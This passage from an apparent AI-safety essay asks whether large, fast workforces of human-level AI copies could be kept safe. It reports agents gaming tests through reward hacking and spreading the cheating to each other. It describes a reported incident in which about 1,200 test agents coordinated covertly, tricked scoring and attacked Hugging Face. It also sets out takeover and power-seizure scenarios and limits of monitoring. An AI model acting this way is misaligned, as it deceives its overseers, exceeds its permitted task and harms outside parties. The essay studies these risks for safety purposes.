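Faster growth need not shorten the acute risk period. An economy that doubles in size still contains companies trying to build AI beyond human control, and they can afford more chips. The period could end if governments prevented anyone from building such AI, if researchers found a way to make it safe and every developer adopted it, or if defenders secured the world's computers so well that an AI could not escape. People disagree about whether any number of human-level minds could achieve any of these.

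### The argument that weak systems cannot perform decisive acts

In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI systems capped at human ability could not do enough to matter strategically. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, publishes an edited version. The relevant part of the argument has five steps.

1. The world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and methods keep improving. Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the most powerful developers all hold back, weaker ones get there later.
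2. A system too weak to be dangerous doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous one. A sponge is perfectly safe too, Yudkowsky remarks, and prevents nothing.
3. While only one or a few developers have AGI, they must therefore use it for something big enough to stop everyone else.
4. No weak system can do anything that big.
5. A system that can do it could also kill everybody, because skills carry over from one task to another. (Nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones.) Its builders would have to rely on its design to keep it safe, since they couldn't rely on its weakness.

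People who discuss this argument call the action in step 3 a pivotal act. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* describes a pivotal act as one that is difficult to carry out but significantly reduces the risk to humanity's survival. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to slightly overestimate how much power the real act would take.

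Whether a capped system can do enough to matter strategically depends on step 4. Yudkowsky supports this step by pointing out that people have looked for a weak act that would work, and nobody has named one. He adds that if people can't solve the problem now, they are counting on a system that can do things they couldn't work out themselves. By definition, a capped copy can't do such things.

But people also leave many things undone that they know how to do, because they have too few skilled workers or too little time. Yudkowsky himself grants that "merely human science and engineering" could overcome every difficulty his essay lists, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. A copy that works around the clock at ten times human speed does a hundred years of full-time work in 2.4 years. The 1,000 copies in the example could therefore do the century of science, but they couldn't provide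 the retries, because Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure with a dangerous system to leave nobody alive to try again.

### The reply that many contributions add up

Holden Karnofsky, who made the early estimate of how many copies could run, doubts that anyone needs a single decisive act. He thinks that human-level AI may be fairly easy to make safe, and that safe systems could then greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The safe systems would research alignment, look for evidence of danger, and monitor and enforce safety standards. Any of several results might then be enough: a cheap alignment method that developers widely adopt, a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or computer security good enough to contain even very capable AI. Karnofsky expects society's handling of AI to be badly flawed but thinks it might still work. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover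 above 10% even if the field of AI safety stops growing and has no surprising insights.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year, or 40% over ten years. If four separate measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, the yearly chance falls to about 2% and the ten-year total to 19%, even though none of them is decisive. Over fifty years, however, the total is still 64%. Yudkowsky's third step is strongest here, because partial measures provide more time, but something still has to end the period of risk. Karnofsky answers that research doesn't have to keep up with ever more capable AI for long, since one good alignment method or one convincing demonstration could change the situation permanently. A large amount of ordinary work might produce either.

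Conjecture, which wanted to use its cognitive emulations for alignment research, similarly thought that researchers could still learn a massive amount about alignment from existing systems and should do so before anyone built stronger ones. It did not estimate how much work this would take.

Karnofsky concedes that human-level AI would also add workers to the research that makes AI more dangerous. A thousand copies of such a system shorten the acute risk period only if their operator assigns them to the right tasks and those tasks can be finished with more human-level labour.

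### What limits each task

One way to sort the tasks is by what limits them. If twice as many competent people would finish in about half the time, the limit is the amount of skilled work available. If the steps have to follow one another and a deadline is close, the limit is speed. If nobody alive could do the task, however long they had, the limit is human ability. And if everyone knows what to do but a government or company refuses, the limit is political consent.

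| Task | Main limit | What a capped workforce could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the world's software | Amount of skilled work | Find faults, repair them, prove programs correct | Persuading owners to install the new versions |
| Verifying an international agreement on AI | Political consent | Check chip sales and satellite images, design monitoring devices | Getting signatures, and access for inspectors |
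| Defending against engineered disease | Speed of trials and factories | Screen orders for DNA, design vaccines | Testing vaccines on people and making them |
| Making AI safe | Amount of work in part, and perhaps reach | Run and analyse experiments on existing models | Ideas that nobody has had |

Extra labour can do little where consent is missing, as the attempt to ban nuclear testing shows. Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996 and built a network of several hundred stations to detect explosions. The network works, but the treaty has never come into force. More seismologists would not change that, because the treaty still needs ratification by several countries, including the United States and China.

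Capped AI workers could help verify an agreement on AI by tracing chips through customs records in every language and designing devices that show what a data centre is computing without revealing its secrets. This might also make governments more willing to agree, since they are reluctant to accept limits when they can't tell whether their rivals are cheating. Yudkowsky's first step suggests that inspection would keep getting harder, because as methods improve, a dangerous project needs fewer chips and is easier to hide.

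Responding to disease is different because so much of the delay is physical. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it in December. Designing it ten times faster would have saved a few days out of eleven months. A capped AI could help more before an outbreak. In the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the results. A first-rate biologist might notice a dangerous order that matched no known germ. No company could afford to have human experts read every order, but copies of an AI with the same skill could read them all. An attacker would then look for a company that didn't screen its orders, so governments would have to require screening everywhere.

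Research on AI safety is the hardest of the four to classify. Some of it is clearly limited by the amount of labour available. Karnofsky expects that many narrow AI workers could each analyse a small part of a larger model and together work out how it reasons. An example from Yudkowsky, though he uses it for another purpose, also suggests that more workers would help. For decades, most neural networks used a component called a sigmoid, which passes training signals poorly through many layers. Its replacement, ReLU, works much better and is very simple. It outputs the larger of its input and zero. Yudkowsky suspects that alignment has equally simple solutions that nobody has found. If so, finding them doesn't take a superhuman mind, and more people searching would probably find them sooner.

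Recognizing the right idea may be harder than coming up with it. Yudkowsky expects many problems with superhuman AI not to appear in weaker systems, such as an AI deliberately behaving well until its builders stop checking. Capped researchers could study only weaker systems and would have to predict how superhuman ones would behave. They may therefore lack evidence as well as ability, and running more copies wouldn't provide evidence about systems that nobody can safely build. A large capped workforce could probably finish much of the experimental work in AI safety, but nobody yet knows whether that would be enough.

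### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Securing software is the task with the best evidence. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. But a search can't show that no vulnerabilities remain, however many it finds.

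Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program behaves as intended. Someone writes an exact statement of what the program must or must not do (the specification), then proves mathematically that the program satisfies it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker examines each step. The best-known program human experts have verified this way is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

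In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which contain code that other programs reuse. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification firm, started from fuzz tests, which engineers had already written to feed a library many odd inputs and see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a specification, and Claude had to prove that no input could cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and every input under 64 megabytes, and the project took a few weeks. Claude also patched bugs it found on the way, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds.

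OpenNET describes about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. If that program's size is typical and a line of ordinary code becomes four or five instructions, each program would be about 4,000 lines of code. At the rate for seL4, proving one program would take roughly 9 person-years, and proving all 239 would take about 2,200. The 1,000 copies in the example, which do the work of 42,000 people, could do that much work in 19 days.

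The true figure is probably much lower. The seL4 proof establishes that the code meets its specification, which is a far stronger result than showing that it never crashes. Tests of the same library also share code. Even if the work were ten times easier, it would still take 220 person-years.

Writing the proofs is the part most like human work done in bulk, because each program is a separate job and human experts have written such proofs before. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model sometimes produces nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. So although shared errors make a thousand copies poor judges of one another's work, they do little harm here as long as some copy eventually writes a valid proof.

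Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem was similar. Andrew Wiles had supplied the difficult ideas in the 1990s, and Claude's job was to formalize the proof. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that people expected this to take years. Claude took 11 days. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped to build the project's software platform, reports that the work required proving 29,500 intermediate theorems, or almost two a minute. Having many agents wasn't enough by itself. Anthropic reports that in several early attempts the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to the new platform, which mapped all the theorems and how they depended on one another.

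Claude was uncapped in both projects, so the library proofs don't show that a system capped at human expert level would have succeeded. The work on seL4 is better evidence that it would have, since human experts proved something stronger there. A capped model might need many more attempts, which would cost money but wouldn't make the proofs less reliable.

### What the proofs leave to people

A checked proof is only as good as its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing realistic assumptions. Both write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the library project supports their argument. Its proofs assume each program runs alone on an idealized machine, and OpenNET notes that they don't cover faults caused by concurrent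 threads, code loaded at runtime, or hardware malfunctions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is verified, because verified systems can still have bugs.

Google DeepMind divided the work this way when it verified the code behind Signal, a secure messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote the specifications under human guidance and a team of agents that wrote the proofs by themselves. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including a description of how the processor behaves. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader could check those 26,000 lines in six and a half working weeks, but would need more than thirty years to check the proofs.

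Choosing a specification means judging what a program's users need, often without existing tests to start from. Human experts can do this, so a cap at expert level wouldn't rule it out. Doing it in bulk would be harder, because no checker can verify that a specification is the right one.

### Why nobody had done it before

Yudkowsky's fourth step contains an objection to all such tasks. Governments and large companies can already hire tens of thousands of people. If a big enough human workforce could secure the world's software, somebody would presumably have hired one, so the remaining problems must be ones people can't solve.

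The conclusion doesn't follow, because people also leave work undone when it costs too much. If the effort grew in proportion to the length of the code, verifying a program to the standard of seL4 would take

person-years = 20 × lines of code ÷ 8,700

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as good early targets. The last row below is for the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers.

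| Software | Lines of code | Person-years | Time for the 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 20 | 4 hours |
| Widely used program | 200,000 | 460 | 4 days |
| Linux kernel | About 40 million | 92,000 | 2.2 years |

These times assume that the copies can divide the work perfectly. In practice, they could not verify seL4 in four hours, because some parts of the proof depend on others. Linux would probably also take more effort per line than seL4, because it is much longer.

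Verifying the 200,000-line program would cost $92 million at $200,000 a year for each expert. Few owners of free software have that much, and few of the people who profit from a shared library will pay to verify it for everyone else. The copies would do the same work for $1 million to $10 million, plus the charge for high speed, based on Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of the price of an hour of debugging with GPT-5. Costs have already changed what people attempt. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that accepted transactions can always pay their fees. It now expects that AI agents could do more than 95% of that proof.

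The reply also depends on speed. Even a government with unlimited money could not have hired verification experts for 460 person-years of work at a week's notice, because very few exist and training more takes years. A defence is worth little if it arrives after the attack, so a task that would take people ten years may be effectively impossible for them during the acute risk period.

Smallpox eradication also depended on organized labour and the decision to pay for it, which were missing for most of the 180 years after Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796. The disease still killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The campaign had a more durable vaccine and a better needle than earlier ones, but most of its success came from health workers who found each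 outbreak and vaccinated the people around it.

The objection still holds where people refuse to adopt the results. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives a third reason why verification is rare, besides missing tools and high cost: people may not adopt verified code once it exists. A hospital that runs twenty-year-old software will not become safer because someone has proved a newer version correct. The library proofs reduce this problem because they apply to compiled code that people already use. Nobody has to install anything unless Claude found a bug, in which case each owner still has to accept the repair, however many copies of the AI are running.

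## Whether the cap still makes AI safe at high speed and in large numbers

Securing the world's software would take a workforce that is both fast and large, but the safety bound rests on experience with human minds that are slow and comparatively few. In steps, the argument for the bound is:

1. Institutions such as courts, employers and police keep people tolerably safe from one another.
2. They manage this because human abilities have limits.
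3. A capped system has the same limits.
4. So the same institutions can keep a capped system safe.

### What institutions rely on

Institutions keep people reasonably safe from ordinary crime, but they have done much worse at restraining governments. In the twentieth century, states run entirely by humans killed tens of millions of their own citizens. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, so nobody knows whether institutions can control them for a thousand years.

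Limited ability is also only part of why institutions work. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which simulates governments staffed by AI agents, draws on research that traces corruption to incentives and the design of organisations rather than to a few bad people. It treats as an open question whether the usual safeguards work when AI agents fill the posts. Conjecture partly concedes the point in a footnote to its 2023 proposal, where it lists emotional, cultural and self-preservational constraints among those that laws take for granted. Yet it expects builders to be able to leave most emotions, values and desires out of a cognitive emulation. If fear were left out, the emulation would lack one of the main things that criminal law relies on.

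| Human trait | How institutions rely on it | What changes with copies |
|---|---|---|
| People are slow | A manager or court can step in before much more happens | At ten times human speed, a copy does four weeks of work between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. |
| Experts are few | Regulators can keep track of people with dangerous skills | An operator can run as many experts as the chips allow |
| People die | Tyrants don't rule forever, and prison takes years from a limited life | An operator can restart a deleted copy from the stored model |
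| People differ | One person's flaw, or one bribe, doesn't affect everyone | Every copy starts with the same flaws |
| People need others' consent | A large crime needs helpers, who may refuse or talk | One person may command the whole workforce |

A capped system can therefore do what a person can, but it lacks most of the other traits that institutions depend on. It is easier to control than a person in some ways, because its operator can read its records without a warrant, test it in staged situations and switch it off. A commenter on Conjecture's proposal wrote that nobody has ever made a safe human, and expected cognitive emulations to be safer because people could turn them off. These advantages might well outweigh the missing traits when there are only a few slow copies, but with a thousand fast ones they help only if somebody has time to check what the copies are doing.

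### How many faults reviewers would miss

Suppose that N is the number of hours of human-equivalent work done in a year and p is the chance of a serious fault in each hour. Let c be the share of faults that turn up in work a reviewer reads, and d the share of those that the reviewer recognizes. Then

missed faults a year = N × p × (1 − c × d)

The 1,000 copies in the example do the work of 42,000 people, or about 87 million hours a year. The other values used here are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for such a workforce.

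Suppose a serious fault, such as approving an unsafe design, happens once in a million hours of work. At that rate, a full-time employee would commit one in nearly 500 years, while the copies together would commit 87 a year.

A company with 42,000 equally careful human employees would also have 87 faults a year. But with one manager for every ten employees, it would have 4,200 people supervising the work. Colleagues would also notice some of one another's mistakes. If reviewing an hour of work takes six minutes, reviewing everything the copies do would also take 4,200 full-time reviewers. Suppose the operator hires only 100, and they recognize 80% of the faults in the work they read.

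| Review | Share of faults in work that reviewers read | Faults missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87 |
| 100 reviewers, random sample | 2.4% | 86 |
| 100 reviewers, with software choosing the most suspicious 2.4% of work | 90% | 24 |
| 4,200 reviewers, everything | 100% | 17 |

With a good filter, 100 reviewers do almost as well as 4,200, but their work is very dull. The filter would send them 40,000 items a week, only one or two of them with real faults, so each reviewer would see a fault about once every 15 months. People find it hard to stay alert for anything that rare. If the reviewers recognized only 40% of the faults, they would miss 56 a year.

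The filter would probably be an AI as well. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two AIs share blind spots. In their economic model, the cost of automating work falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time. Firms then find it profitable to use unverified AI, partly because other people bear much of the risk. Good reviewers also become scarcer, since automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge such work. These conclusions come from theory rather than measurement, but a firm with 4,200 reviewers might plausibly be tempted to dismiss most of them to save money.

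The missed faults matter less if someone can undo them. Institutions put up with many errors because they can issue refunds, recall products and retry cases. Even 87 serious faults a year might be acceptable in insurance claims, but one could be too many in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

### One flaw in every copy

So far the calculation covers only the average number of faults, but using identical copies also changes how the faults are distributed. Suppose an unusual situation leads one worker in 1,000 to do something disastrous. If 1,000 different people face it, about one of them will fail, and the chance of ten or more failing is roughly one in ten million. If 1,000 copies with identical reactions face it, they have a 99.9% chance of all avoiding failure and a 0.1% chance of all failing. The average is the same, but if the copies fail, no colleagues are left to contain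 the damage.

Real copies are less uniform than this, because they work on different things and models choose their words partly at random. But *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes joint failure among agents built on the same model as "no longer a conjecture". An error can also spread from a single copy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when agents use each other's output, one invented fact can become an accepted premise for all the agents that build on it.

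In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate this risk. Many arguments that current models are safe depend on evidence that the models have no hidden goal that they pursue everywhere. But Anderson argues that a large group could become dangerous without such a goal, because something in a shared environment, such as a file that all the copies read, might trigger the same bad behaviour in every copy at once. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring an AI with a model from a different family.

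### Groups that behave worse than their members

Apparently, an operator cannot avoid these problems just by making sure that each copy is safe by itself, because safety is not compositional. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a property as compositional if a group has it whenever every member does. Weighing less than a tonne, for example, is not compositional, because members who each weigh less than a tonne can together weigh more.

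Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which American federal agencies had acted against companies. One was to find ways for a regional bank to raise its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two were software projects in which the most profitable design was harmful.

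The teams did better than the single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused the job more often, which explains part of the gap, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. Team members concentrated on their narrow part of the job and lost sight of restrictions on the whole. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, whereas an employee who objects in a human firm can at least slow things down.

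Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model behaves this way, and they mostly used models from 2025. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams' proposals lower, so the gap didn't come only from the AI grader.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined how misconduct spreads from one agent to another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents to report any task they couldn't complete and not to tailor their code to the tests. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. In most of the experiments, agents could see a record of their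 teammates' earlier work.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Six neighbours in a network of 256 agents, none of them cheating | 2% |
| Six neighbours in a network of 256 agents, at least one of them cheating | 44% |

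Even in teams that began with an empty record, and so had no bad example to follow, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that read that sentence while working alone, 30 cheated. Most of them apparently took a description of how the checking worked as permission to cheat.

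The results count against supervision that relies on catching offenders. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents who then saw the cheat went on to cheat themselves. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the offender reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. When an honest agent gave a warning before the record marked the cheat as accepted, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came afterward.

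Other results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Fresh agents given only a predecessor's notes cheated in 39% of cases if the predecessor had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it hadn't, so little of the cheating spread through the notes. In the large networks, where Vaid had planted one cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the same networks moved on to a second problem.

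Vaid's evidence is also narrow. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The network comparison is weaker than the others, because agents with a cheating neighbour may have differed from the rest in other ways. But a cap on ability would not have prevented any of this cheating, since a novice programmer could write a program that returns the answer a test checks for.

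### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of agents about as large as the one in the example misbehaved during a test that wasn't designed to study misconduct. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. The investigators, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

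About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, so they worked together to trick the automatic scoring. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They were trying to defeat a check that the scoring did not include.

The group achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents became coordinators and assigned work to others. One sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the rest of the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own results.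 At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. Agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but were inclined to help their peers.

Nearly every failure discussed so far occurred in this case. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and they shared a willingness to cheat. The agents acted faster than their supervisors. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Hugging Face shut out the last of them two days after the attack became serious, and by then most had already stopped running.

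Reading the records afterwards was nearly as hard as supervising the agents would have been. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent around $400,000 on AI agents to analyse them, which produced more than a thousand pages of writing. Wijk and colleagues found that these analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

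One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot. But it is imperfect evidence about capped systems, because the models had no cap and may well have been better at hacking than most human professionals. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test, as Anderson notes, and had weakened the models' usual reluctance to help with hacking. The main model was unreleased, and OpenAI never intended to sell it. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test programs were impossible to break into in the permitted way, which gave agents a strong reason to cheat. Agents that weren't already looking for ways to cheat probably wouldn't have found the message board.

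The advantage of working as a group may also have been smaller than it looks. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated swarm found about as many security flaws as separate agents using the same number of tokens. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where attackers have to act before defenders respond.

Even so, little of what went wrong depended on superhuman ability. People also pass messages, divide up work, follow their peers and sacrifice themselves for a group. A capped system that reasoned as people do could presumably do the same, and the cap would give it no reason not to. An attack by 1,200 capped agents would probably have been less skilful, but it could have begun in the same way.

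### A thousand von Neumanns

The agents in July had a narrow goal, and the harm was limited. On Clearer Thinking, Connor Leahy described a similar group with a broader goal. He asked listeners to imagine thousands of copies of an AI that is as clever as John von Neumann, has read every book, never sleeps, reasons ten times as fast as a person and has no mercy or fear. Someone tells 1,000 of the copies to make as much money as possible. Leahy thought such a group could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. He also proposed cognitive emulation, and the group he described is almost identical to the example of a capped workforce.

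Spencer Greenberg, the host, broke the claim into three steps: 1,000 von Neumanns make a billion dollars, use the money to run another 100,000 copies, and have those copies build an army of drones. He found each step plausible, but a chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely. If each of the three has a 70% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is 34%. Intelligence may also not be enough. The real von Neumann worked on the first atomic bombs with many of the best scientists of the time, and the project still needed about $2 billion and more than 100,000 workers. A thousand copies of him with only an internet connection would have to hire, deceive or threaten many people, and some of those people would go to the police.

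Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than humans could be dangerous if there were enough of them. His 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which estimated how many copies could run, assumes AIs that can do only what a person working remotely can do. Several hundred million of them would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He argues that if those people would alarm us, the AIs should too.

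Karnofsky argues that if people tried to switch off the servers, a large population of AIs could probably find some that were safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting human allies. Dividing the AIs among rival companies and governments would not help if the AIs sided with one another. There would probably be warning signs, as there are before civil wars, but people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

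The essay assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they cooperate, and it leaves the reasons for later. It therefore shows that a large enough hostile population could be dangerous even if its ability is capped, but it doesn't show that such a population would be hostile. The numbers are also far larger than in the example, but they no longer seem remote. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at the lower speed would do the work of 42 million people.

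### Power for whoever gives the orders

Leahy said that a cognitive emulation told to shoot its user in the foot would take off the whole leg. The harm in this example starts with a person giving an order, and perfectly obedient copies would make that person more dangerous. Conjecture presents the change from accidents to misuse as progress, which it is if few people command capped systems and those people are decent.

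Dictators have always needed soldiers, tax collectors and clerks. If a plot needs 500 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that none of them does is less than 1%. If copies of one AI model do the work instead, the plotters need only that model to obey. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee behind AI 2027, told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He was talking about superintelligent AI, but clerks and soldiers have only human ability, so capped AI with robots could replace them just as well.

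Identical copies could also make a plot to seize power harder. If developers trained a model to refuse to help with one, and the training worked, every copy would refuse, whereas no army can guarantee that all its soldiers would. But a plotter can hide the purpose by dividing the work. Anderson recounts a case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers used Claude to break an espionage campaign into innocent-looking jobs for other copies of Claude. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that individually acceptable help can make a harmful project feasible by removing whatever was holding it back.

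Laws that limit who commands the copies could fail in the same way as limits on emergency powers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that these powers, from the Roman dictatorship to modern constitutions, have tended to expand and become normal once any restraint on them weakened. One of the strongest restraints has been that officials and soldiers might disobey.

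An operator could also order the copies to build an uncapped successor, and no institution has yet stopped people from trying to build one. The copies might even start the work without an order. Leahy thinks that AIs pursuing almost any goal would want to become more capable, much as an ambitious person would take a pill that made them ten times smarter. An operator could forbid such research and monitor the copies for it, but safety would then depend on the ban and the monitoring as well as the cap.

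### What defenders of the cap can reply

Conjecture describes a system that builds a separate module for each human-level task while a person stays in control. The design excludes autonomous agents and swarms, so Conjecture never proposed releasing 1,000 independent minds. Leahy said on Clearer Thinking that a cognitive emulation is not an agent and has no personality, and that the user has to supply the will. If so, it would not find a message board and decide on its own to join an attack.

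This answers most of the evidence from groups of agents, if the restriction lasts. Leahy doubted it would, because the easiest ways to break the guarantees often make the system stronger. A user could feed the system's output back to it as its next instruction in a loop, tell it to invent a dangerous technology and leave it running. Leahy said this would break the bound and could be fatal. He imagined a 200-page safety manual, and state-level security to keep the system away from people who would ignore the manual. OpenAI also meant its agents to work in isolation, but they found each other within about a day.

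Staying in control also takes time. If a person needs six minutes to approve each hour of work, one person can direct at most the equivalent of ten full-time workers. The 1,000 copies would then need 4,200 people to direct them, whereas Leahy envisions one user working as 1,001 minds. Limiting the speed and number of copies would make supervision easier but reduce output.

Defenders can also point out that people would be able to read a cognitive emulation's reasoning. This would be a large improvement, because Vaid notes that the reasoning current models write down can leave out the real causes of what they do, while Conjecture wants a trace of the steps that actually produced the result. But there would still be too much to read. Epoch AI puts the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute, and people read perhaps 250, so reading all the reasoning of a workforce equal to 42,000 people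 would take about 64,000 full-time readers. People could instead read a sample or only the suspicious cases, but they would then be relying on the filter again, with its blind spots.

Readable reasoning also helps only if somebody acts on it. The agents in July often wrote openly about cheating, and Wijk and colleagues quote them doing so. In a short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI might have caught them early if its monitoring had been switched on. This is probably the most encouraging fact about the incident for defenders of the cap.

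Finally, because the copies are identical, an operator can test one and learn something about all of them, whereas a hospital has to assess every surgeon separately. If a system gets through n independent trials without a fault, its fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that faults happen less than once in a million hours would take three million faultless hours, which the 1,000 copies could work in under two weeks. Showing that the whole workforce would commit fewer than one fault a year would take 262 million faultless hours, or three years of its entire output.

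The tests prove this much only if the copies later work in conditions like those of the tests. In Vaid's experiments, the same model cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone and in 94% after it saw an accepted cheat. Someone who had tested it only alone would have badly misjudged the team. An operator can test teams too, but a team can go wrong in many more ways than a single copy, depending on which members it has, what they have seen and the order in which they speak.

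Pooling what the copies learn would also make the test results outdated. A company that updated its model every few hours, as Cursor can, would replace it dozens of times during a two-week test.

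## Limits on speed and numbers, and what they cost

If a cap on reach is not enough to keep a large, fast workforce safe, a developer or regulator can add more limits. The table compares five of them.

| Limit | Failure it makes less likely | How an inspector could check it | Useful work it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | Harm spreads before anyone can step in | Time the system on standard tasks | Most where each step needs the result of the last |
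| Maximum number of copies | The workforce grows too large to supervise | Count chips and read data-centre logs | Most where the work divides easily |
| No communication between copies | Copies plan together or spread misconduct | Inspect network connections and shared files | Little where jobs are separate |
| A human decision at each step | Copies take a long series of actions nobody intended | Compare approvals with the record of actions | Depends on how long copies wait for an answer |
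| Confinement to one domain | Harm reaches the outside world | Test for forbidden skills and block outside access | Everything outside the domain |

A speed limit is hard to define. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who proposed holding an AI's hardware to human limits, admit that counting operations is not enough, because the brain may use inefficient methods and a better-designed program could outthink a person with fewer operations. They suggest building in delays instead, for example by making a decision take longer when the options are more uncertain, as it does for people. Such a delay would be easy for an inspector to verify, but also easy for an operator to remove.

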